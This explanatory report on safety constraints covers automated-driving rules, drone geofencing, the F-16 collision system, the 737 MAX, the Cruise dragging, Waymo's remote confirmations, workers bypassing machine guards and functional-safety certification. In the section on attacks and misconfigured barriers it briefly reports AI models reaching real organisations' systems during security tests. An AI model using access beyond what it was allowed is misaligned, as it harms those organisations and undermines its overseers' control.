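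The system may operate only while the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take control. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the signal before starting the manoeuvre, well above the 2.72 seconds drivers needed on average in the takeover experiments. A car at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the system has to keep driving safely while it waits.

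The regulation also supplies numbers of the kind that the German traffic rules lack. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. The researchers who formalised the motorway rules required only 7 metres between two cars at 72 km/h. Another rule covers vehicles that cut in at a lower speed. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than

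$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. If the car is 10 metres per second faster, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. For closer cut-ins, the regulation does not expect the car to avoid every crash.

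The driver can override the system at any time by steering, braking or accelerating. The car must record when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over, which helps investigators determine who was in control. Manufacturers have sold few cars with such a system, so there is little evidence from crashes. The UN forum responsible for the regulation has also drafted a broader one for automated driving. The draft relies less on fixed numbers and more on a structured argument from the manufacturer, supported by evidence, that the whole system is safe.

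### A speed limit that the driver can ignore

Since July 2024, EU law has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car. The car reads speed limits from road signs with a camera, often combined with a digital map, and responds when the driver exceeds them. The manufacturer can choose a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or automatic speed control. The driver can override even automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator harder. Drivers can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

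The first two options are not architectural constraints, because the car can keep travelling at 150 km/h while it beeps. Legislators had reason not to require a fixed limit, because the predicate "the car is exceeding the speed limit" depends on the car's information about the limit, which can be wrong. A camera can read a sign meant for the exit lane, and a map can miss last week's roadworks. If a car took the motorway limit to be 50 km/h and enforced it, the driver behind might not brake in time.

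In British field trials led by researchers at the University of Leeds in the 2000s, drivers sped less in cars with a speed limiter they could override, but those with the most to gain in safety tended to override it more. Safety campaigners have predicted that the technology could prevent a substantial share of road deaths. Their predictions come from trials and models, many of them based on stronger systems than a warning sound, so they are a poor guide to what cars that beep will achieve.

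### DJI removes its own limit

The drone manufacturer DJI blocked flights in restricted zones for about a decade. Its drones compared their satellite position with a map of places such as airports and prisons, and would not take off or fly inside the most sensitive ones. Pilots could unlock some other zones themselves through a verified account, but had to apply to DJI to unlock the strictest. US law did not require any of this, so a private company was deciding where its customers could fly, as Lessig had warned programmers might.

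In January 2025, DJI replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It had already made a similar change in much of Europe. The company said that the pilot is ultimately responsible for a flight and that aviation authorities had developed their own tools since the blocks began. One of these is Remote ID, a US requirement for most registered drones to broadcast their identity and position. The blocks had also inconvenienced people with permission to fly, including emergency services that needed to launch quickly.

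Critics thought DJI was giving up a cheap and effective protection. Brendan Schulman, who used to lead the company's policy work, warned that the change could have a large effect on pilots who know little about airspace rules. A warning is least likely to help these pilots, because they may not understand what they are dismissing. The timing also looked bad because a drone had hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles and damaged its wing a few days before the announcement, although the change can't have caused that collision.

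In Grossi and colleagues' terms, DJI moved from regimentation to sanctioning. The drone can now enter the zone, and the authorities have to identify the pilot and impose a penalty. The number of dangerous flights the blocks prevented is very hard to measure. A blocked flight produces no accident report, and a pilot who meant to break the law could choose another brand or modify the drone. A rise in airspace violations after January 2025 would suggest that the blocks had worked, but the number of drones and the quality of detection are also changing.

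### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

The US Air Force has used an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters since 2014. Pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn or become so absorbed in a target that they don't notice the ground approaching. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

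This is runtime assurance with a human as the unverified controller. Its designers required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that interrupted them without need. It therefore acts at almost the last moment, when a competent pilot would already have pulled up. The pilot can override a recovery or turn the system off.

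By the mid-2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving at least a dozen F-16s. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn, and the system pulled the aircraft up while he was still unconscious. These counts are unusually good evidence of prevented accidents because investigators have the flight data and know where the ground was, so they can calculate what would have happened without the recovery. The count doesn't include crashes the system failed to prevent.

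### Who controls each limit

| Limit | Who set it | Who can override it | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and guards under the Machinery Regulation | EU legislators, with details from manufacturers and standards | Technicians, in a restricted mode | None yet for the new rules |
| Automated lane keeping | UN negotiators | The driver, at any time | Approval tests, but few cars on the road |
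| Intelligent speed assistance | EU legislators, with a choice of methods for manufacturers | The driver, at any time | Less speeding in earlier trials of stronger systems |
| DJI's flight blocks | DJI | DJI, or the pilot in some zones | No reliable count of prevented flights |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | The US Air Force and the system's developers | The pilot | At least a dozen aircraft saved |

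The F-16 system has the best record, and its condition is also the easiest to evaluate, because mountains stay still and pilots never want to hit one. The warehouse arm must avoid people as they move around, and speed assistance must determine a limit that changes with the signs. A firm therefore shouldn't expect a constraint on the arm to be similarly reliable just because the mechanism is similar.

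The record also shows that a limit people can override can still work well if the people in danger have no reason to override it. An F-16 pilot who is about to hit a mountain wants the aircraft to pull up. But a driver who is late for work may want to exceed the speed limit, and a drone pilot who wants a picture of a wildfire may dismiss the warning. The arm's operators want to avoid injury, but they may also have a parcel quota that gives them a reason to override the limit.

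## Why can a machine that obeys its constraints still cause harm?

A constraint can cause or allow harm even when nobody has switched it off and it is working as its designers intended. A sensor may give it a wrong reading, or the state its designers chose as safe may be dangerous. If the machine has to wait for human approval, the people responsible may not be able to keep up. Each of these problems has occurred on a large scale in aircraft or cars, and each has a partial remedy.

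### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX with a new function called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System). A wing loses lift if its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, grows too large, so MCAS moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down when the measured angle passed a threshold.

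On this flight the reading was about 21 degrees too high because the sensor was misaligned. MCAS pushed the nose down although the wing was in no danger of losing lift. The pilots brought it back up and MCAS pushed it down again, more than twenty times. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. One, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), was that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. The investigators also criticised pilot training, incomplete reporting of earlier faults, and the oversight of MCAS's design and certification (Bellamy, 2019).

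The sensor reading was above the angle-of-attack threshold, but the aircraft's actual angle was not. MCAS then did what its designers had specified. A check that met all of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor would have accepted the same false reading, because none of those conditions concerns the quality of the measurement.

MCAS also had more power than a relay, because it could issue commands of its own. A wrong reading can make the warehouse arm's relay stop the arm when nobody is there, which delays work by a few seconds, but it could make MCAS fly a working aircraft into the sea.

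Following guidance from the US aviation regulator, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to such an error within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air crew took longer. Investigators concluded that the repeated activations led to interactions that the crew didn't understand or know how to resolve. A day earlier, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The override could help only if the crew recognised in time that they needed it. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157 people.

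World of Aviation reports that Boeing's main remedy was to have MCAS compare both sensors before it acts. If they disagree, MCAS stays off. Boeing also limited it to one activation each time the angle rises too high, so a false reading can no longer make it push the nose down repeatedly.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. MCAS can switch off when this happens, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. But the warehouse arm has to stop if its two scanners disagree about whether a person is there, because switching off the protection would be the worst choice. Comparison also can't detect an error that both sensors share, such as ice on both or the same mistake in their software.

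### False stops and missed people

Stopping whenever the scanners disagree is safe, but it adds to the number of times the arm stops for no reason. Even a very good detector produces a lot of these. Suppose the arm's software checks for people ten times a second, and each check of an empty floor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the number of false stops per hour is

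$$10 \times 3600 \times 0.001 = 36.$$

If a worker needs 20 seconds to look around and restart the arm, it stands idle for 12 minutes of every hour.

The firm could make the detector less sensitive. Suppose the software gives each reading a score, and the arm stops when the score passes a threshold. Scores for an empty floor follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When somebody is there, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is still 1. These numbers are invented, but any detector with overlapping scores has the same problem.

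| Threshold | False stops | Readings that miss a person |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 36 an hour | 0.2% |
| 4.03 | 1 an hour | 2.4% |
| 4.50 | 1 in an eight-hour shift | 6.7% |

Cutting the false stops to one a shift makes a missed reading about 37 times as likely.

This may be less serious than it sounds, because the next check comes a tenth of a second later. At the laxest threshold, the chance of missing someone three times in a row is only about 0.03% if the errors are independent. By the same reasoning, false stops would almost disappear if the firm stopped the arm only after three detections in a row. But the extra 0.2 seconds would add 52 centimetres to the protective distance, just as the slower camera system would.

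But real errors tend to follow a pattern. The scanner has a blind spot behind a pillar, for example, and a reflective strip on a parked forklift can set off the alarm for minutes. Waiting for three readings helps with random noise but hardly helps with either of these errors.

Adding scanners can reduce both false stops and misses. Suppose each scanner has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a person on any check. If the arm stops when either of two scanners detects someone, misses fall to 0.01% but false stops double to 72 an hour. If it stops only when both do, there is one false stop in about 28 hours, but misses rise to 2%. With three scanners and a majority vote, false stops fall to about one in nine hours and misses to 0.03%. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Three scanners of the same model, facing the same sunlit window, can all fail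 together. Using different kinds of sensor, such as a laser scanner, a camera and a pressure mat, makes that less likely, but it costs more and the firm has to maintain three kinds of device.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

A correct measurement doesn't settle what the machine should do next. For the arm, the usual response has been to stop and apply the brakes. A car has at least two options, staying where it is or pulling over to the side of the road. Pulling over is better in many situations because it gets the car out of traffic.

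On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

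| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The woman enters the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at about 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
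| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a fault mode that slows the car to a halt |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

It had dragged her about six metres, at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. In its recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, Cruise said the car was designed to pull over after many collisions and stay put after others, depending on who was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the impact seemed. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car made the wrong choice because its software had incorrectly determined where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was.

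Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name is too strong, because the term only means a stable, stopped state that should reduce the risk of a crash, without guaranteeing that the risk is minimal. The term also covers only the end of the manoeuvre, and the danger to the woman arose before that point.

A rough calculation shows how confident the software should have been before moving. Let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car, $H$ the harm from dragging them, and $C$ the expected harm from leaving the car in its lane. Pulling over is better only if

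$$pH < C.$$

If dragging a person is a thousand times as bad as blocking the lane, the software must be more than 99.9% certain that nobody is there before the car moves. It had far less assurance than that, since the car had been tracking the woman until shortly before the impact and the cameras had her legs in view throughout. Koopman argues that when a system has just lost track of a pedestrian who was probably hit, it shouldn't move again without at least the approval of remote staff. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

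The fault mode that ended the dragging relied on a mismatch between the turning of the wheels and the car's motion, which is much simpler to measure than what the failed systems were measuring. Without this fault mode, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. Such a crude check is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on recognising a person, though here it acted only after several seconds.

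Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to update the system that had wrongly moved the car after the crash (NHTSA, 2023). Regulators had trouble finding out about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials the next day, according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In most of those briefings, staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event over a poor internet connection, and didn't mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's permit.

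Staying put after any contact with a person is probably the best default, but it isn't safe either. When the Cruise car finally stopped, a tyre was resting on the woman's leg. A car stopped in a lane can also cause a second crash or block an ambulance.

Other machines have no stationary safe state. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay up. Freezing is safer than letting go if a surgical robot is holding an artery closed, but more dangerous if it is pressing an instrument into tissue. Even for the warehouse arm, braking is wrong if the gripper has pinned somebody's hand against a shelf. A colleague then needs a way to release the brakes and push the arm back by hand. Designers can plan a different response for each situation they think of, but the machine still has to recognise which situation it is in, which Cruise's software failed to do.

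### Waymo's requests for confirmation

Asking a person before moving, as Koopman suggests, works if somebody is free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

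Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They can do this alone, but sometimes a car first requests confirmation from remote staff that its choice is safe. On the day of the outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

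Waymo's post contains no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, but invented ones show how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 1,000 cars share 40 remote workers, and each request takes 30 seconds, so the workers can answer 80 a minute. On a normal day each car asks once in 30 minutes of driving. That makes 33 requests a minute, and hardly anyone waits. During the power cut each car asks once in every five minutes of driving. If $Q$ cars are waiting, the others generate $(1000 - Q)/5$ requests a minute, and the queue stops growing when this equals the number that the workers can answer:

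$$\frac{1000 - Q}{5} = 80 \;\Rightarrow\; Q = 600.$$

So 600 of the 1,000 cars are stopped at any moment, each for an average of seven and a half minutes. On an ordinary day the workers would have been busy less than half the time, and a manager looking at that figure would have had no reason to hire more.

The example treats each car as separate, so the result looks better than it would on a street. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in the order they arrive may clear a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting.

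An unanswered request costs little in Besanson's purchasing example, but a car that waits ten minutes in a junction is itself the problem.

Waymo's remedy was mostly to reduce the number of requests. During the outage, it paused the service and had cars pull over and return to their depots in waves. Afterwards, it began sending the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders. If the outage information cut requests to one per car every 15 minutes of driving, the load in the example above would fall to 67 a minute, which the workers could handle.

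This solves the problem by removing some of the human checks. That may well be right, since the cars crossed thousands of dark signals, but the company's post doesn't show how often the confirmations had caught a mistake. The fix is also specific to power cuts. An earthquake or a flood could cause a different surge of requests and take down the mobile network that carries them. A firm that relies on remote approval therefore needs to know how many requests its staff can answer when every machine sends one at once, and each machine needs an acceptable fallback when no answer comes.

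The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in the warehouse. If one supervisor is responsible for restarting five arms, each with 36 false stops an hour, she gets a restart request every 20 seconds. She will either fall behind or start pressing the button without looking, which is a form of automation bias.

### Guards that workers bypass

She could also tape over the scanner. In 2004, researchers for the German accident insurers tried to find out how common this is. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports the answers of 940 people connected with metalworking firms, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on machines, permanently or temporarily. The firms' own safety specialists estimated just under a third. Both figures are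 estimates. An inspector can't easily count bypassed guards, because over 90% of the bypasses the researchers examined were quick to undo.

The researchers also collected details of 202 machines on which inspectors had found a bypass or workers had shown them one. Most of the machines were not old. About three-quarters of the bypasses needed no special tool or key, and the average bypass took 12 minutes. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown how to do it.

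The workers bypassed guards mostly to work faster, watch the tool as it cut, or clear a fault without shutting everything down. On 30 to 40% of the machines where people had bypassed a guard for automatic running or for setting up, they could not do the job safely with the guard in place. In more than two-thirds of cases, the workers didn't restore the guard for normal production.

The operators also thought the danger was small. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the added risk at 2.5 on average, while the inspectors rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the operators' low rating to experience, since someone who has bypassed a guard many times without injury comes to see bypassing it as harmless. Yet accidents or near misses had happened on about a fifth of these machines, though the bypass did not cause all of them.

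A newer survey ran from 2020 to 2022 with 839 respondents, again mostly safety specialists but from many industries. *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, from the German insurers' umbrella body DGUV, gives their average estimate as 27.2% of machines with a bypassed guard, including 10% where the bypass was permanent. For wood and metal firms, the estimate was 29.6%. The older figure of 37% counts guards rather than machines. If all machines had the same number of guards, at least 37% of machines would have had a bypassed one, so the newer figure suggests a decline. More than half of the respondents also believed that the problem had shrunk over ten years. But both surveys collected impressions, and the second recruited people partly through social media.

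| Finding in the newer survey | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Workers bypass guards most often to find and clear faults | 63.3% |
| A supervisor had known of at least one bypass | 50.8% |
| Movable guards, such as gates, are bypassed often or constantly | 45.4% |
| Light barriers, mats and similar devices are bypassed often or constantly | 14.9% |
| The manufacturer's staff had bypassed a guard on site | 21.3% |

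In workplaces where supervisors had tolerated a bypass, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had one, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and were about twice as likely to report an accident from a bypass. Poor machine design may explain some of these differences, because it gives workers a reason to bypass a machine and supervisors a reason to tolerate it.

The best remedy is to design the machine so that nobody needs the bypass. *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, makes reducing the incentive to bypass safeguards the main aim. A window in the fence would let a worker watch the gripper, and a slow mode with a hold-to-run button would let a technician clear a jam while the arm still has power. Workers bypass light barriers less often than gates, probably because light barriers get in the way less.

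This also changes the choice of threshold for the scanner. At the strictest setting in the earlier table, it misses a person on 0.2% of readings. If 36 false stops an hour drive the workers to switch it off for a tenth of the shift, the average becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.2\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 10.2\%,$$

which is worse than the 6.7% of the laxest setting. A firm that considers only how the detector performs while it is on may choose the setting that protects people least.

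Good design doesn't fully remove the incentive to defeat guards, because working in a slow mode still takes longer. In the newer survey, 72.4% of respondents favoured "intelligent" guards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part, but like any detector, these sometimes raise false alarms and miss people. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto, 2022), which summarises the same survey, concludes that supervisors are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are both easy to use and hard to defeat, though half the respondents knew of a case in which a supervisor had watched someone defeat a guard and not intervened.

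### Attacks and misconfigured barriers

Workers who bypass a guard know it is gone, though colleagues on another shift may not. An attack or a configuration error can remove the protection without anyone on the floor noticing. In 2017, intruders planted malicious software in an industrial plant's safety controller, a device that shuts equipment down when conditions become dangerous. Protection can also be missing from the start. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's AI models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. They got in through what Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, calls a misconfigured test.

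The firm can guard against intruders by keeping the arm's safety controller off the warehouse network and requiring a physical key before anyone changes its program. This doesn't help if the technician who turns the key has brought an infected laptop. The most direct way to guard against misconfiguration is to attempt the forbidden action. An engineer can place a dummy inside the one-metre limit and command the arm to move, first from the planning software, then from the handheld controller and the maintenance port. A successful block shows that the protection works on that route on that day. The firm has to repeat the test after every repair, software update or wiring change, and it can test only the routes somebody has thought of.

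## How can anyone show that a constraint is reliable enough?

Besides testing each route with a dummy, the warehouse firm has to decide how often the arm's protection may fail over the years and find evidence that it fails less often than that. This is a matter of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Yang and colleagues say that frameworks for digital AI have no counterpart to functional safety certification. The numerical targets used in functional safety are realistic for a relay but very hard to verify for a neural network.

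### Dangerous failures per hour

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, which covers machine controls, defines five performance levels, from a to e. When a machine uses a safety function often, as the arm does, both standards express the target as dangerous failures per hour. A relay that sticks closed has failed dangerously because it can no longer cut the power, while one that sticks open only stops the arm.

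The last column of the table gives how long one machine would have to run without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the upper limit of each range.

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 | Failure-free running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a | 3.4 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | b | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | c | 114 years |
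| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | d | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | e | 3,420 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | none | 34,200 years |

The 2011 edition of ISO's robot standard generally asked for level d.

If failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of running for $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, the test has to last so long that a machine with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

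$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

For one failure in ten million hours, $T$ is about 30 million hours, or about 3,400 machine-years. A firm with 100 identical arms running day and night would need 34 years. If one arm failed dangerously during the test, $T$ would rise to about 47 million hours.

Staging the dangerous situation speeds up testing, but not by enough. If a worker approaches the arm five times an hour and every missed approach counts as a dangerous failure, the protection may miss at most one approach in 50 million. Showing this takes 150 million approaches without a miss. A test rig that sent a dummy towards the arm every ten seconds would need more than 47 years.

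### Adding up the parts of a relay circuit

Engineers avoid these waiting times for the gate interlock by testing its parts. A switch wears out with use, so a rig that operates it once a second can put it through two million cycles in 23 days. Manufacturers summarise such tests in a figure called B10D. In a university chapter on machinery safety, Lundteigen defines B10 as the number of cycles after which 10% of the components have failed, and B10D as the same figure counting only dangerous failures.

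Suppose the switch and the relay each have a B10D of two million cycles, and workers open the gate five times an hour. Each part then fails dangerously at a rate of about

$$\frac{0.1 \times 5}{2{,}000{,}000} = 2.5 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

and the two together at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. That number falls in the range for level d, but ISO 13849 also looks at the structure of the circuit. A single chain of parts with nothing to check it can claim level c at most.

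The designer can add a second switch and relay, so that the arm stops if either chain works. If a technician tests both chains every 4,000 hours, the rate at which both fail independently in the same interval is $(5 \times 10^{-7})^2 \times 4000 = 10^{-9}$ per hour. But one event, such as a flood or a forklift that crushes both cables, can disable both chains. If 2% of failures are shared, a value that ISO 13849 assumes when the designer has taken enough precautions, shared failures add $10^{-8}$ per hour. That is ten times the rate from independent failures, but the total is still well below $10^{-7}$ per hour.

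*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues) works through many real circuits in this way, down to the individual component. For more complicated circuits, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) explains how to use Markov models, which calculate how a circuit moves between working, partly failed and failed states.

All of this covers only parts that break at random. IEC (2022), slides from the organisation that publishes IEC 61508, contrasts these random failures with systematic ones, which come from causes such as a wrong specification, a software error or careless maintenance. Boeing's decision to let MCAS rely on one sensor is a cause of this kind, since a perfectly built MCAS would have had the same flaw. IEC gives systematic failures as the reason for having SILs.

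Software doesn't wear out, so it has no B10D. The standards instead require more rigorous specification, review and testing at each higher level. A short program that brakes the arm can go through this process because engineers can check every line against its specification. But the link between a rigorous process and a particular failure rate is mostly an assumption, since nobody has run the software for 3,400 years to measure the rate.

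### Why a neural network is different

If the firm replaces the scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognises people, engineers can still calculate how often the camera or the processor will break, but not how often the network will overlook somebody. That depends on what people look like in this warehouse, how they move and how the light falls on them. A test in which the network finds 99.99% of the people is evidence of that rate only for images similar to those in the test.

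The process-based approach doesn't help much either. Nobody can write a rule that defines what a person looks like in pixels, so engineers have no complete specification to check the network against. They also can't tell from its millions of numerical weights whether it will recognise a worker crouching under a tarpaulin. Researchers can prove for some networks that slightly brighter or darker pixels won't change the output, but those proofs don't cover a change as large as a worker crouching instead of standing.

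Duplicating the network is less effective than duplicating a relay. Suppose two networks each miss one approach in 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same approach once in 100 million, which meets the target of one in 50 million. If they share just 10% of their errors, perhaps because both learned from photographs of people standing up, they miss the same approach once in 100,000, which is 500 times the target rate.

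This is a limit of the available methods, and better ones may come. For now, the safest design has a guarantee that does not depend on the network. A certified laser scanner detects anything within a set distance without having to recognize a person. The drawback is that it also stops the arm for a stray pallet.

### What the new standards propose

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is a first attempt to connect AI with functional safety. It sorts AI by how much a safety function depends on it. If a separate relay can always stop the arm, the arm's parcel-picking model matters much less in this scheme than a network that itself decides whether to stop. The report also classifies AI technology by whether existing standards can cover it, extra methods could fill the gaps, or no adequate methods are known. A network that recognises people would probably fall into the second or third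 class, depending on how much its designers can show about it.

The report contains guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to add requirements and worked examples.

ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers start with the hazards identified for the whole vehicle and derive requirements for the AI from them, such as how early the car must detect a pedestrian in rain. They then have to show that the training and test data cover those conditions, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and keep monitoring the AI on the road. The specification sets no universal detection rate that would make a car safe enough.

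In the European Union, a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request, could turn such methods into a legal test. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, authorities must presume that a system that meets it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

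The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they released a draft on quality management for comment and agreed on faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. By the end of 2025, the Official Journal had cited none of the standards. The delay was one reason the Commission proposed postponing the duties.

Even finished standards may settle less than manufacturers hope. An accuracy standard can specify how to measure and report a detection rate, but it must cover robot arms, exam-marking software and medical scanners, so it will probably leave the acceptable rate to the manufacturer. Someone still has to argue that the chosen rate is good enough for a particular robot arm in the warehouse where it works.

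### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires the manufacturer to make one. It was first published in 2020, and Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the case has to address, and it requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a required number of test miles or a pass mark.

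A case for the arm might begin with the claim "in this warehouse, the arm stops before anyone can touch it". This claim follows from the protective distance of 1.09 metres calculated earlier if five other claims are true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone who comes within 1.09 m | Failure data for its parts, and dummies sent from every side | A blind spot behind a pillar |
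| The arm stops within 0.4 s of detection | 1,000 timed stops | Worn brakes |
| No command moves the arm while the relay is open | Wiring inspection, and attempts from every control | A second power supply |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Measurements of people on that floor | A worker who jogs |
| Workers leave the scanner switched on | Unannounced inspections | Tape over the lens |

Laying the argument out this way makes its weak points easy to find. The first three claims rest on measurements of equipment, but the last two rest on how people behave at work, and no calculation about relays can make those two more certain. If the firm is 99% sure of each claim and its doubts are independent, it can be only about 95% sure of all five. A calculated failure rate of one in ten million hours means little if there is a 5% chance that at least one of the claims is false.

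Critics object that the people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that starting from the claim that a system is safe encourages people to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the design flaws that led to the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

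The objection is serious, but an audit or risk assessment written by the same people would have the same bias. The column of disproofs helps a little if someone with no stake in the result fills it in. UL 4600 also calls for manufacturers to keep measuring whether the claims in the case still hold once the product is in use. The warehouse could count how often the arm is still moving more than 0.4 seconds after the scanner detects someone within 1.09 metres. One such event would disprove the claim about stopping time.

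### Changes after approval

All of this evidence applies to one version of the arm. If the manufacturer installs new software, the count of failure-free hours strictly speaking restarts from zero, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the protection. This is another reason to keep the protection separate from the trained model, as runtime assurance does.

UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021, requires vehicle manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. They must record which software versions each approved vehicle type uses and check before each update whether it affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, they must go back to the authorities. The regulation also requires protection against tampering, and a vehicle must return to its previous version or a safe state if an update fails. These rules make it possible to find out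 which software a car was running, but they don't establish that the update fixed the problem. They also don't apply in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

A network can get worse without any update because its surroundings change. Engineers call this drift. For example, the warehouse might issue new dark jackets or move the arm next to a window. The firm could watch for drift by repeating the dummy tests every month, with the dummies dressed in whatever the workers are wearing.

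*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes making safety fixes small enough to check. A model suggests actions, and a separate, much smaller component, the "safety oracle", scores them and reports how uncertain it is. If people find a dangerous action that the oracle passed, they correct the oracle and leave the model unchanged. Each correction is tested to check that it hasn't broken anything that worked before, then released with a digital signature and a version number. The operator installs it on a few machines first and can withdraw it.

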